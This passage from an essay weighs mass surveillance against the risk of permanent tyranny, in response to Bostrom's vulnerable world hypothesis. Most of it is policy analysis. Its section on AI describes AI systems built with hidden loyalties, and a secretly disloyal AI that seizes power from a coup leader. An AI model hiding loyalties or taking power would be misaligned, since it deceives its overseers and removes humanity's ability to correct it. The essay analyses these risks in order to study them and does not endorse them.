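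He therefore considers building the system in advance and keeping it on standby, using little of its power until an emergency. He admits that even a standby system would carry some of the dangers of one in full use, since a later government could turn it on its own citizens. He calls such a system "turnkey totalitarianism", and the chance that it would lead to a permanent tyranny matters a lot for existential risk. But he thinks that building it carefully in calm times might be safer than building it hastily during a crisis.

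The argument about timing makes the demand much harder to limit. If states need the system before there is any sign of a particular danger, the absence of such signs is no reason to do without it. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) notes that the hypothesis can't be tested in the usual way, because it covers all possible future technologies. A world can be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it. Nielsen imagines a planet with sands made of magnesium grains and a carbon dioxide atmosphere, which normally prevents fires. Its inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But once they understood enough chemistry, any of them could use a little oxygen and a spark to start a fire that consumed everything.

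Nielsen contrasts the hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which any technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if governance stays as it is. He thinks most people involved in science and technology assume something like this, often without having considered the alternative. The record so far fits both hypotheses, so how likely people think such a technology is will depend largely on their prior beliefs.

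### What Bostrom leaves open

Many readers have taken the paper as a proposal for mass surveillance. Futurism, a technology news site, reported in 2019 that Bostrom argues mass government surveillance "will be necessary" to save humanity from its own technology. Cherwell, the Oxford student newspaper, reported in *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor* that he had argued in favour of mass surveillance. But the same article quotes his correction that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance".

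Bostrom's claim is conditional. If the urn contains a black ball of the easy nukes kind, and no milder measure works against it, civilization could survive only with something like the High-tech Panopticon. He regards it as an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says his argument provides a *pro tanto* reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. He thinks its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he gives no figure for that probability.

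However, proportionality is only a first approximation. Under the hypothesis, humanity will reach a dangerous level of technology "at some point", which might be next year or in 500 years. Someone who was sure the urn contained a black ball, but expected nobody to draw it for centuries, would have little reason to put tags on people now. The case for tagging is also weaker if the system might fail, and the figures above suggest it easily could.

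Bostrom says he writes almost nothing about the drawbacks of his remedies. He does note that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try something better. But he does not weigh these dangers against the benefits, and he warns readers not to conclude that the arguments against his remedies are weak. At TED he stressed the "huge downsides" and "massive risks" of both remedies.

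The misreading is still understandable. The paper appeared in a policy journal and opens with a list of policy implications, including that a general defence against black balls would need real-time worldwide surveillance. Both the paper and the later essay end with a call for people who can influence policing or global governance to consider that fundamental changes might be the only general solution. Someone in government could read that as advice. But the paper examines only one side of the question in depth, so it cannot justify building the surveillance system, and Bostrom does not say that it does. Nielsen likewise describes the panopticon as an extreme solution, best considered only if the hypothesis is very likely to be true and a catastrophic technology is imminent.

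Bostrom suggests it may be prudent to begin with partial measures in the fields where black balls seem most likely, especially biotechnology. Governments could check the backgrounds of workers in certain laboratories, track dangerous materials and strengthen the treaty that bans biological weapons. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that not every laboratory would need its own synthesis machine. Governments would then have only a small number of places to step in if a technique turned out to be dangerous.

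Such measures can work well while few people have the necessary skills. If 100,000 specialists could make a devastating germ, and one person in a million would want to, the expected number of attackers among them is 0.1. Screening the specialists would reduce that number further, though it would also have to catch people who trained in order to attack. If easier methods spread the ability to 10 million people, the expected number rises to ten, and screening the staff of a few laboratories would no longer be enough. This is why Bostrom warns that partial measures may protect civilization only for a time.

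## Can the risk be brought that low with less control?

Screening the staff of a few laboratories works only while few people have the skills to do enormous harm. In *The Case for Tyranny*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2020) says he thinks this cannot last, and that humanity may eventually need to monitor everybody closely to survive. He admits choosing the title to attract readers, and describes "a pretty intrusive state" without concentration camps or bans on criticizing the government.

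### Huemer's argument

Huemer expects new technology to keep three features that almost every advance has had so far. It is more potent, so users can do more with it. It is more efficient, so the same effect takes less money, time and skill. And people can misuse it, as the September 11 hijackers did when they used airliners full of fuel as weapons. If this continues long enough, Huemer argues, one person will be able to destroy everything, cheaply and easily. Humans are so diverse that somebody among 8 billion would want to, and he expects the species would be gone the next day.

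Huemer thinks freedom has been almost entirely a good thing until now. He says free societies have more crime than the Soviet bloc did, where the state spied on everyone, but a lone criminal could kill only a few people, so the harm from the extra crime was limited. Some commenters doubted the Soviet example, and one said his parents had seen hardly any violent crime there but a huge amount of bribery and theft of state property. Huemer's main point still holds, because even a small amount of crime would be too much if a single crime could end the species.

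He quickly dismisses gentler measures. Tight control of the most dangerous technologies has worked because there are so few of them, but if there were many more, governments might not know in advance what to restrict. They might not know what to defend against either, and he thinks destroying things generally takes fewer resources than protecting them. The remaining option is to monitor everyone, especially, he says, government officials. He asks readers to suggest something better.

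The extrapolation is the step most open to doubt. More potent and efficient technology helps defenders as well as attackers, so Huemer's three features do not show that the attackers will win. One person can destroy everything only if attack becomes and remains stronger than defence. Bostrom claims less than Huemer, since he leaves open whether any technology that would give one person this power exists.

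### Has destruction become easier?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see a data series showing this trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs or hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the existential risk researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons in 2018 using an index of theoretical lethality. The index rises extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb. But by this index nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

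One commenter replied that thieves don't pay to build the weapons they steal. Cost is also a poor guide to the danger because explosive power can be cheap. Nielsen cites an estimate for an American hydrogen bomb that works out at about $8,000 per kiloton of explosive power, less than the same energy would cost as electricity. So nuclear weapons stay out of private hands because plutonium and enriched uranium are hard to get, and a single discovery could change that.

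Hanson's evidence counts against the idea that ordinary progress is steadily giving individuals more destructive power. It is much weaker evidence against a sudden discovery like Bostrom's easy nukes, because past trends don't predict such discoveries. The first atomic bomb came only twelve years after Szilard thought of a chain reaction in 1933, and the trend in explosives up to then would not have predicted it.

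Hanson also worries that extreme cases make bad policy. Preventing some unlikely disasters would take more governance and preventing others would take less, and weighing them against each other is very hard. He would rather improve the quality of governance in general. That is sensible, but people who want existential risk below 1 in 95 million per century cannot ignore unlikely disasters, because a risk that low consists almost entirely of them. They can still act on his point by giving the same attention to the unlikely disasters that stronger governance could cause.

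### Surveillance with limits

A surveillance system can be narrow in one respect and sweeping in another. Its designers have to settle what it forbids, whom it watches, what information it collects, who decides how to use that information, and whether anyone can shut it down. Huemer's proposal specifies only that the system would watch everyone.

Bostrom's argument supports forbidding only acts that almost everyone strongly condemns, including most of the country's powerful groups. This limit would protect political dissent in any country divided about it. It would do less for very small minorities, since even 1 per cent of the world's population is 82 million people. It would not protect the privacy of people who obey the law.

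Governments can watch fewer people when an attack requires something rare. For biotechnology, Bostrom suggests stricter checks on the customers of laboratory suppliers and better protection for whistleblowers, among other measures. A commenter on Huemer's essay proposes making manufacturers liable for what customers do with dangerous products, which would give manufacturers a strong reason to check their buyers. But liability deters companies by threatening them with later losses, and no court would be left to impose those losses after human extinction. None of these measures would help if an attack needed only common household ingredients.

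The police could also learn less about the people they do watch. In a 2018 talk, the researcher Ben Garfinkel compared an officer who opens a bag to look for a bomb with one who uses a sniffer dog. The first officer sees everything in the bag, while the second learns only whether it contains explosives. Similarly, a cryptographic technique called secure multiparty computation lets several parties answer a question about their combined records without showing the records to one another.

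Garfinkel's example is a robber who strikes three banks. The police traditionally collect the records of every phone near each bank and look for one that was near all three. Suppose a city has a million phones, and a random 1 per cent of them are near each bank at the time. The police would collect about 30,000 records, and on average one innocent phone would be on all three lists by chance. An encrypted search would show them only that phone and the robber's. The search works well because the police know what pattern to look for. A plotter's behaviour is much harder to describe in advance when nobody has used the weapon before.

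Several writers use the term "structured transparency" for systems that control who learns what, and for which purpose. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) discusses three obstacles to such control. Anyone who receives information can copy and reuse it. Information also comes in bundles, as when people prove their age with a licence that also shows their address. And whoever oversees the system needs overseeing too. The paper argues that new cryptographic tools make all three obstacles less fundamental than they look.

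The engineer Eric Drexler sketches a full system in AI Prospects' *Security without Dystopia*. AI programs search rich data inside a secure boundary for signs of bombs, hijackings or bioterrorism, but can report only specific kinds of threat. Human investigators can ask only a limited number of questions, all about particular cases, which prevents mass surveillance by people. Strong evidence of a serious threat unlocks more information, much as a subpoena does. Drexler admits that larger systems are more complex, can fail in more ways and are harder to trust.

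### Who holds the keys

Bostrom suggests that several independent parties should have to give permission before a surveillance system operates. The benefit depends on how many of them must agree. Suppose there are five keyholders, and each has a 10 per cent chance over some period of falling under the control of people who would abuse the system, and a 5 per cent chance in an emergency of being unreachable or refusing by mistake. If all these events are independent, the results are as follows.

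| Permission needed from | Chance that abusers get control | Chance that a real emergency request fails |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 1 in 100,000 | 23% |
| Any three | 0.9% | 1 in 860 |
| Any two | 8% | 1 in 33,000 |
| Any one | 41% | 1 in 3 million |

If one successful attack would devastate civilization and 8,200 people attempted one, the police could miss only about 1 in 78,000 attempts. Only the rule with the weakest protection against abuse would meet that standard, because any safeguard that can block an abusive request will sometimes block a legitimate one.

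A better design would let the system respond at once to a short list of threats, but require the consent of all five keyholders to change the list, for example by adding "organizing a strike". The system would still miss a new method of attack until the keyholders agreed to add it. The keyholders must also be independent. If one government appoints all five, the chance of abuse under the strictest rule is closer to 10 per cent than to 1 in 100,000.

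Outsiders can also check that the operators follow the rules. Garfinkel describes work on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An agency could prove that it had applied the approved procedure, and that the procedure had properties such as fairness, without publishing details that would help people evade it. Cryptographers have designed a similar scheme for secret court orders, in which judges, police and companies publicly commit to records that they can keep sealed.

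Shutting the system down is the hardest thing to guarantee. Drexler proposes permissions that overseers can revoke, and time limits after which records are sealed, but these safeguards work only if the government respects them. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines cameras in every home that officials switch on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the system would be difficult to remove and could fall to people who "seek to use it against us". A government that controls the cameras and the police can replace the software and the people who hold the keys. Limits on hardware are more durable, because a later government cannot switch on cameras that were never installed.

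Nielsen sets the most ambitious goal, which he calls provably beneficial surveillance. It would guarantee liberties at least as good as today's while detecting and suppressing catastrophic threats. He wants very strong guarantees of whatever kind fits, since he thinks a mathematical proof of the whole thing is impossible. He is encouraged that companies such as Apple seem to have done little harm with their data, although Apple knows more about him than the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, knew about most citizens. He also notes that governments have usually built surveillance with little outside oversight or competition, so designers have many untried options. But he offers no design, and Apple is an imperfect comparison because, unlike a government, it cannot arrest anyone.

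Others would end secrecy for everyone, including officials. The forum post *The Transparent Society* suggests that a surveillance state might be less prone to tyranny if people "just let data be free". Citizens could then watch the police as closely as the police watched them. However, they might see an abuse and be unable to stop it. Complete openness would also be dangerous in the very situation that calls for surveillance, because everyone could watch a plotter or a scientist work out how to make the weapon.

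Even a well-run surveillance system would have drawbacks. Bostrom expects that people who think everything they do is on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". Critics add that new ideas often need privacy to develop, and that governments would be tempted to neglect other protections if the system seemed to work. Defenders reply that people get used to being watched, as the British have with street cameras, and that some conformity is better than mass death. This reply is reasonable if the surveillance is necessary, which depends on whether less intrusive measures could reduce the risk enough.

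### Making attacks harmless

Defence has a great advantage over policing because it works without anyone knowing who the attackers are. An epidemic grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. Suppose a germ would normally spread from each person to six others. If cleaner indoor air halves transmission, good masks halve it again and a vaccine fully protects 40 per cent of people, the figure falls to 0.9 (6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6) and the outbreak dies out. None of the three measures would be enough alone. If the germ normally spread to 15 others, each infected person would still infect more than two even with all three in place.

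Vaccines usually work against one germ or a few related ones, so attackers could get around them by making a different one. Air filters and masks work against almost anything that spreads through the air, including germs nobody has thought of yet. This partly answers Huemer's objection that we cannot prepare for threats we cannot foresee.

Partial defences also make the police's task much easier. If the police stopped 99 per cent of 8,200 attempts, 82 would get through. If good defences left each of those with a 1 in 1,000 chance of devastating civilization, the expected number of disasters would be 0.08, and there would be about a 92 per cent chance of none. Without the defences, the police would have to stop more than 99.998 per cent of attempts to do as well. This assumes that the defences fail independently, but if one attacker found a germ that passed through every filter, others could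 copy it.

Huemer's example of why defence loses comes from the Cold War. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, told the Soviets that if they built a missile defence, the United States would build more missiles, which was cheaper. The cheaper side could win because the two superpowers had roughly similar budgets. But the apocalyptic residual would be far poorer than the rest of humanity. If 8,200 attackers spent $10,000 each and everyone else spent $100 a year on protection, the defenders would outspend them 10,000 to one. Defence could then succeed even if it were hundreds of times less efficient than attack, but extra spending wouldn't help where defence is impossible, as it might be against a nuclear bomb in the middle of a city.

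It also helps to think of destructive power as dependent on the surroundings. Nielsen points out that fire is much less dangerous in a place with fire-resistant materials, fire engines and building codes. Bostrom likewise says that a vulnerability can close again once people can afford to keep the damage to an acceptable level. He therefore proposes developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his own version "d/acc", where the d stands mainly for defence. He wants people to keep accelerating technology but favour tools that protect over tools that attack or concentrate power.

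Nielsen thinks both proposals leave out who will pay. A filter in a school also protects people outside it, so the school has too little reason to buy one, and markets undersupply this kind of protection. Taxes on technologies that harm others are a standard remedy, and Buterin and others are working on new ways to fund public goods. These measures involve much less control than surveillance, but somebody still has to decide which technologies are protective, and the same research can often be used for protection or harm. A cheaper way to make vaccines, for example, may also be a cheaper way to make germs. Nielsen is also uneasy about how much power goes to the people who design the technology everyone else relies on.

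Refuges protect the species rather than every person in it. A remote, well-stocked community that survived a pandemic and could rebuild would turn an existential catastrophe into a terrible but temporary one. If refuges worked nine times out of ten, they would cut the existential risk from pandemics by a factor of ten. They would not save the billions outside, so someone who accepted Bostrom's lower bar for devastation would still want more protection.

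### Fewer attackers and a map of the dangers

Ćirković proposes two other ways to avoid the Panopticon. One is to reduce the apocalyptic residual by countering totalitarian movements and helping people leave them. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death, comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade Earth. Totalitarianism may well turn real people into would-be destroyers in a similar way, but a novel is not evidence of how many people this happens to.

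Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, which seems to leave little room for reaching the target with less control. On the same assumptions, cutting the residual by nine-tenths would reduce the risk by about a quarter, and cutting it by 99 per cent by only about half. Huemer is just as doubtful about a proposal by the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu to improve people's moral dispositions, perhaps by biological means. He replies that evolution shaped us to survive, yet some people kill themselves, and that every culture teaches people not to murder, yet some still do. Such influences make suicide and murder rare, but not rare enough if 8 billion people could each destroy the world.

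However, Bostrom's figure applies to a world with no other protection, where there would be more than enough attackers for most of the possible technologies even after the cut. If policing and defences have already reduced the expected number of successful attacks to 0.08, halving the number of attackers reduces it to 0.04, which halves the risk. Reducing the number of attackers therefore does little on its own but is valuable alongside other measures.

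Ćirković also proposes mapping the possible technologies to find the black balls before anyone draws them. He compares Bostrom to a driver who gives up on a broken car because it has thousands of parts, when a mechanic with a rough mental map of the engine could fix it. The technology map would show which inventions lead to which, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game. Forecasters already do this on a small scale with patent analysis, expert surveys and simulations. With such a map, governments could restrict a few lines of research, which would burden some scientists rather than everybody.

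The map would also show attackers where to look. Nielsen fears that merely naming some dangers might be almost enough to bring them about. A map will also have gaps, because the number of possible technologies is far too large to explore. Ćirković answers that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible, and he does not expect the map to guarantee safety. A partial, closely guarded map could still help governments avoid some dangers, but nobody could use it to show that the remaining risk was 1 in 95 million.

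### Might the risk fall without new controls?

Ord has suggested that humanity may face only a limited stock of new dangers. If each new technology were risky only when people first tried it, the total risk would stay small. Ten technologies with a one-off risk of 1 per cent each would add up to a little under 10 per cent, about the size of Ord's whole risk budget. This reasoning works for accidents like those that worried the collider physicists, because a new kind of experiment that does no harm the first few hundred times is probably safe. It doesn't work for easy nukes, because the danger lasts as long as anyone remembers the method. For dangers like that, a limited stock helps only if each one comes with a lasting defence.

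Settling other planets would spread the risk. Suppose humanity had four self-sufficient settlements, each with an independent 1 per cent risk of destruction per century, and the survivors always rebuilt any lost settlements before the next century. The chance of losing all four in the same century would be 1 in 100 million, which is just low enough for the billion-year target, even though Ord considers reducing a world's risk to 1 per cent per century only an excellent start. Ćirković calls space settlement the strongest protection against almost all existential risks, partly because people could test dangerous technologies far from everyone else.

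The calculation depends on the disasters being independent. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance per century of a war, a germ or a hostile AI that reached all four settlements, the total risk would be about 1 in 1,000 and the number of settlements would hardly matter. Settlement is also a long way off. Huemer agrees that an interplanetary civilization would be very hard to destroy, but he thinks we are much closer to world-destroying technology than to permanent settlements elsewhere. Ćirković accepts that settlement is not a near-term prospect.

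Economic growth might also reduce risk. Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* models a society that divides its workers and researchers between consumption and safety. As people get richer, another dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they spend more on safety. Suppose, for example, that a person's wellbeing in a year is the logarithm of their income divided by $500. Someone with $5,000 would then pay about 2.3 per cent of their income to remove a 1 per cent chance of losing that year of life, while someone with $50,000 would pay about 4.6 per cent. In the model, risk therefore rises at first and later falls. Faster growth makes the early period more dangerous but gets society through it sooner.

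Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since written a new version, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution presented in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). They object to models in which a society that stops inventing is perfectly safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, stopping leaves people exposed to it forever, whereas progress can bring a technical solution and the wealth to pay for safety. They conclude that risk is typically lowest when the rate of technological growth is above zero, and that this rate may easily be high.

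Suppose existing technology carries a risk of 0.1 per cent a year until people find a solution, which will take 100 years at the present pace of research. Research adds a risk of 0.02 per cent a year, and doubling its pace quadruples that yearly risk because people have less time to be careful. The total risk before the solution arrives is then about 11 per cent at the present pace, 9 per cent at twice the pace, 11 per cent at five times and 19 per cent at ten times. If research stopped, the risk from existing technology would continue at 0.1 per cent a year and catastrophe would eventually be certain.

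Some defenders of rapid progress conclude that society should let many people invent freely and quickly, so that an antidote arrives before a danger or soon after it. If a dangerous technology had a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, humanity would have a 35 per cent chance of surviving until an antidote that took ten years, and a 59 per cent chance if it took five. But an antidote protects no one until people make and distribute it. An attacker might release a germ within weeks of learning how to make it, while a vaccine would have to reach billions of people. If Huemer is right that humanity would last only a day, no antidote could feasibly arrive in time.

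The growth models also leave out several things that matter for control. In Aschenbrenner's model, the risk comes from consumption, as it does with pollution, so Thorstad doubts that the model fits new inventions. In the models, a planner chooses for society as a whole, but a comment on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objects that governments may spend money on war and dangerous technology because they fear falling behind or being conquered, however rich their citizens are. A rich society that is willing to pay for safety might also spend its money on either air filters or Bostrom's freedom tags.

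### Where near-total monitoring is the only known answer

Most of the dangers Bostrom describes do not require watching everyone. Nuclear weapons need rare materials, which governments can guard. If a first strike became safe for the attacker, inspectors would have to watch missile sites and submarines, not private homes. Drexler notes that the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other limited inspections of missile sites and factories while keeping most of their secrets. Dangerous physics experiments take place in a few large laboratories, where outsiders can review them. Even in Bostrom's "worse global warming", emissions take time to build up, so the authorities can punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who go unpunished.

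Bostrom thinks surveillance might be important against some dangers that involve large numbers of people. He imagines a growing "runaway mob" that kills anyone who refuses to join. A state might need great power to stop such a mob, but because a mob is easy to see, the state would not need to know beforehand what everyone was doing at home.

Near-total monitoring is the only known answer when one person or a small group can cause a disaster with common materials, the preparations look like ordinary life, a few successes would be enough to devastate civilization, and no affordable defence works. If any one of these conditions is missing, a less intrusive answer becomes possible. Nuclear weapons that were easy to make would meet all four, at least in cities. So would a germ that anyone could make at home and that spread too fast for filters and vaccines. No known technology meets all four,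 but biotechnology seems the likeliest to produce one that does, which is a good reason to build the filters and protect the chokepoints now.

Even in that case, monitoring would not keep the risk near zero for long. If there were 8,200 attempts per century and one success would cause an existential catastrophe, police who stopped 99.9999 per cent of attempts would leave a risk of about 0.8 per cent per century. Ord's example schedule allows that much risk in the first two centuries but not in the third or any later one. The monitoring system would also have to last, and in *High risk, low reward* Thorstad doubts that institutions founded today will have successors in millions of years.

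Monitoring could at most give people time to find a defence or settle other worlds. A government that proposed monitoring to reach a near-zero target would therefore have to explain what would eventually replace it, and would have a reason to design the system so that later generations could dismantle it.

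## Does the target also rule out permanent tyranny?

A monitoring system that later generations could not dismantle might itself be an existential catastrophe. Ord counts an unrecoverable dystopia as one, along with extinction, so a near-zero target also covers the risk that a government's precautions lead to such a dystopia. Defenders of these targets therefore have a good answer to people who worry about surveillance. Even someone who cared only about existential risk would have a reason to oppose total control, because beyond some point more control makes an existential catastrophe more likely.

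The danger is usually called lock-in, which means that a political or social order becomes so stable that later generations cannot change it. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, quotes Ord's test, which is whether entering the regime locked off "almost all our potential for a worthy future". A regime that fell after two centuries could still count as an existential catastrophe if it left humanity more likely to collapse or die out than to recover. If humanity still had all its old chances once the regime ended, Ord would call the episode a dark age.

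### Why tyrannies have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan posted extracts from his chapter "The Totalitarian Threat" on Econlib in 2005, before it appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. In them, he says the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last very long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China began to relax after Mao's death. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or the world was lucky.

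Caplan's answer depends on succession. A dictator's successors may not share his convictions, especially if they know that people live better elsewhere. A regime could keep its future leaders ignorant of the outside world, but it would then fall dangerously behind freer countries, as long as any exist. Caplan therefore sees two great dangers: any technology that helps solve the problem of succession, and movement towards world government, which would leave no freer countries to compare with.

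Bostrom similarly warns that global governance could create a "single point of failure". Suppose ten independent states each have a 10 per cent chance of falling under a tyranny that would never reform itself, and that one surviving free state is enough to undermine the tyrannies. The chance that all ten fall is 1 in 10 billion, whereas a single world state would face the full 10 per cent risk.

For the attacks Bostrom fears, the same calculation favours a single state. If each state's police had a 1 per cent chance of letting a world-ending attack through, ten separate states would together run a risk of nearly 10 per cent, and a single state only 1 per cent. Uniting the world would therefore lower the risk of such an attack but raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Treating states as independent probably overstates the increase in tyranny risk, since tyranny can spread from one country to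 the next, as fascism did in Europe between the wars.

Caplan distrusts the motives for unification as well as its results. In a later Econlib post (2008), he describes a scenario in which exaggerated fears of doomsday become the reason for a world government that then turns totalitarian. According to 80,000 Hours, he sees fascism and communism as movements built on the idea that only great sacrifices could save the world from a grave danger. A campaign for near-zero risk also starts from a grave danger, though most of its supporters draw very different conclusions.

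One reader replied to Caplan that a planned world federation would be safer than he thinks, because a would-be despot could not use a foreign enemy as an excuse for emergency powers. Another answered that governments already ignore the limits in their constitutions, and would do so more readily if nobody could leave. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* also objects that people could no longer "vote with their feet". The argument about foreign enemies is also weak for a government set up to catch hidden plotters, because it would always have an enemy at home to use as an excuse.

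Caplan estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. That is about 0.5 per cent per century. Ord's example schedule allows a total risk of about 6.5 per cent over the first ten centuries, so this danger alone would account for roughly three-quarters of that. However, a regime that lasts a thousand years may still end with humanity's prospects intact, and 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower. Its later overview, *Stable totalitarianism*, puts the chance over roughly the next century below 1 per cent.

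All these figures are guesses, and Caplan says he has never lost a night's sleep over the scenario. But even a 0.5 per cent risk of permanent tyranny would use up half the risk that Ord's schedule allows for the first century.

### Rule without supporters

No oppressive regime has lasted unchanged for more than a century or so. 80,000 Hours attributes this to competition from other states, resistance at home and the problem of succession, and thinks advanced AI could help a dictator overcome all three.

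The clearest effect is on resistance. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems loyal to one person did all this work, strikes would achieve little, and the ruler could discard even those who had helped in the takeover. The leaders of an AI company might also build hidden loyalties into their systems, which each generation of AI could pass on to the next, eventually reaching military robots. Forethought thinks the leaders of such a coup could stay in power indefinitely.

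In Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon, human officers review the alarms. Replacing them with AI would make the system cheaper, and probably better at catching plotters. But officers can refuse to hunt down dissidents, and replacing them would remove that protection against tyranny.

AI could help with succession too. 80,000 Hours imagines a dictator who orders an AI to keep pursuing certain goals after the dictator's death, using digital error correction to stop the goals from drifting. To illustrate how much this could matter, suppose a human regime gets a new leader every 20 years, and each has a 90 per cent chance of keeping it unchanged. The regime then has a 59 per cent chance of lasting a century unchanged, but only a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

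Suppose that five computers each store a copy of the AI's goals and restore the majority version every year. Each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption in any year. The goals change only if at least three copies fail in the same year, which has a chance of about 1 in 100 million. The goals would have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years.

Every copy would share any error in the original goals, and an AI can lose power even if its goals stay the same. *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, is the most extensive discussion 80,000 Hours has seen of whether a ruler could do this. It argues that institutions built on advanced AI could competently pursue almost any fixed goals for millions of years.

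Several other writers expect something similar. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on the potential for "infinitely stable dictatorships". *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a country or company could turn a temporary technological lead into permanent dominance, and that liberal democracies could become authoritarian. A democracy that builds a surveillance system has less protection than it may think. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems under different kinds of regime and found that choices that help authoritarianism, such as pooling huge amounts of data and leaving gaps in oversight, recur across political systems. The AI was not necessarily advanced or even accurate.

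On the other side, *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that in the longer term AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because a regime cannot threaten or punish an AI agent that disobeys, and automation may leave it with large numbers of redundant and disaffected citizens. But a less secure regime would not necessarily leave its subjects better off. Forethought considers a coup leader whose AI is secretly disloyal, and expects that the coup might succeed until the AI took power for itself.

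Ord notes that technology also helps rebels, for example through encrypted messages, and leaves open which side it will favour. Total surveillance would probably remove this advantage. Bostrom points out that the Panopticon's operators could watch what people typed and read on their screens, so they would never need to break a code.

### A toy model of control

If both too little control and too much are dangerous, the lowest total risk lies somewhere in between. A simple model with invented numbers shows how this works. Let c be the degree of control, from 0 for no new controls to 1 for total control. Suppose the risk of extinction per century is

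1% × 10^(−3c)

so that total control makes extinction a thousand times less likely. Suppose the risk of lock-in per century is

0.5% × c²

so that the first controls add very little risk of a permanent tyranny and the last ones add a lot. The final column of the table shows the total if the lock-in risk is only a tenth as large.

| Degree of control (c) | Extinction risk | Lock-in risk | Total | Total with a tenth of the lock-in risk |
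|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.25% | 0.02% | 0.27% | 0.25% |
| 0.41 | 0.059% | 0.084% | 0.14% | 0.067% |
| 0.67 | 0.01% | 0.22% | 0.23% | 0.032% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.051% |

Adding control reduces total risk until the next step adds as much lock-in risk as it removes extinction risk. This happens when 6.9 × 10^(−3c) = c, which gives c ≈ 0.41 and a total risk of about 0.14 per cent. Total control carries about three and a half times that risk, almost all of it from lock-in. So someone with a near-zero target who believed these numbers would want some control, but far less than the Panopticon.

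They would also miss their target. A risk of 0.14 per cent per century is low enough for the first 19 centuries of Ord's schedule but too high for the 20th. In this model, no amount of control is enough by itself to meet the billion-year target, because even if total control carried no risk of lock-in, the remaining extinction risk would be 1 in 100,000, about 950 times what that target allows.

Measures that make attacks harmless do much better. If they cut the risk of extinction tenfold at every level of control, the best level, c, falls to about 0.19 and the total risk to about 0.045 per cent. People would be safer from both extinction and tyranny, because they would need less control.

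The model may be too favorable to control, since it leaves out Ćirković's worry that surveillance radicalizes people. Suppose that total control creates ten times as many attackers, so that it cuts the risk of extinction only a hundredfold. The lowest total risk then rises to about 0.22 per cent. The best value of c also rises, to about 0.49, because it takes more control to get the same protection. Someone who cared only about total risk would therefore respond to this backlash with more surveillance.

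### What the total leaves out

The model has no term for the harm that control does to the people living under it. That matches the target, under which oppression counts only if it destroys most of humanity's potential or makes that more likely. The Khmer Rouge murdered about a quarter of Cambodia's population in four years. A regime that did the same to the whole world today would kill about 2 billion people, well above Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization. Yet if the regime then fell and humanity recovered fully, it would add nothing to existential risk.

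Even a permanent loss of freedom may not be an existential catastrophe. The strong world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example is not one, because it reduces the future's value by only 5 per cent. The target therefore gives reasons to avoid the worst tyrannies, but hardly any to avoid a century of secret police or a mildly repressive order that never ends. Anyone who objects to these has to appeal to other considerations, such as rights or the interests of people alive at the time.

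The protection the target does offer against permanent tyranny depends on an estimate of lock-in risk, which nobody can make reliably. If the lock-in risk in the model is a tenth as large, the best value of c rises from 0.41 to about 0.67, or two-thirds of the way to total control. Caplan and 80,000 Hours might easily differ by a factor of ten about the real risk. Officials who wanted more surveillance would have an incentive to choose the lower estimate, and it would be hard to prove them wrong.

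People also disagree about which regimes are unrecoverable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that concentrated power alone does not establish permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts it must explain why the available ways of correcting abuses would fail. This is a fair standard for predictions, but it would be a dangerous rule for deciding when to stop adding controls, because a government could keep adding them as long as one court or newspaper still seemed to work.

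The change may also be too gradual to notice. Hadshar said in an interview with Qureshi that gradual shifts of power could matter as much as a coup. There may be no year in which a country's institutions visibly lose the ability to correct its rulers. Ord classifies dystopias partly by whether their inhabitants want them, and people who wanted theirs would presumably deny that anything had gone wrong.

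### Getting there first

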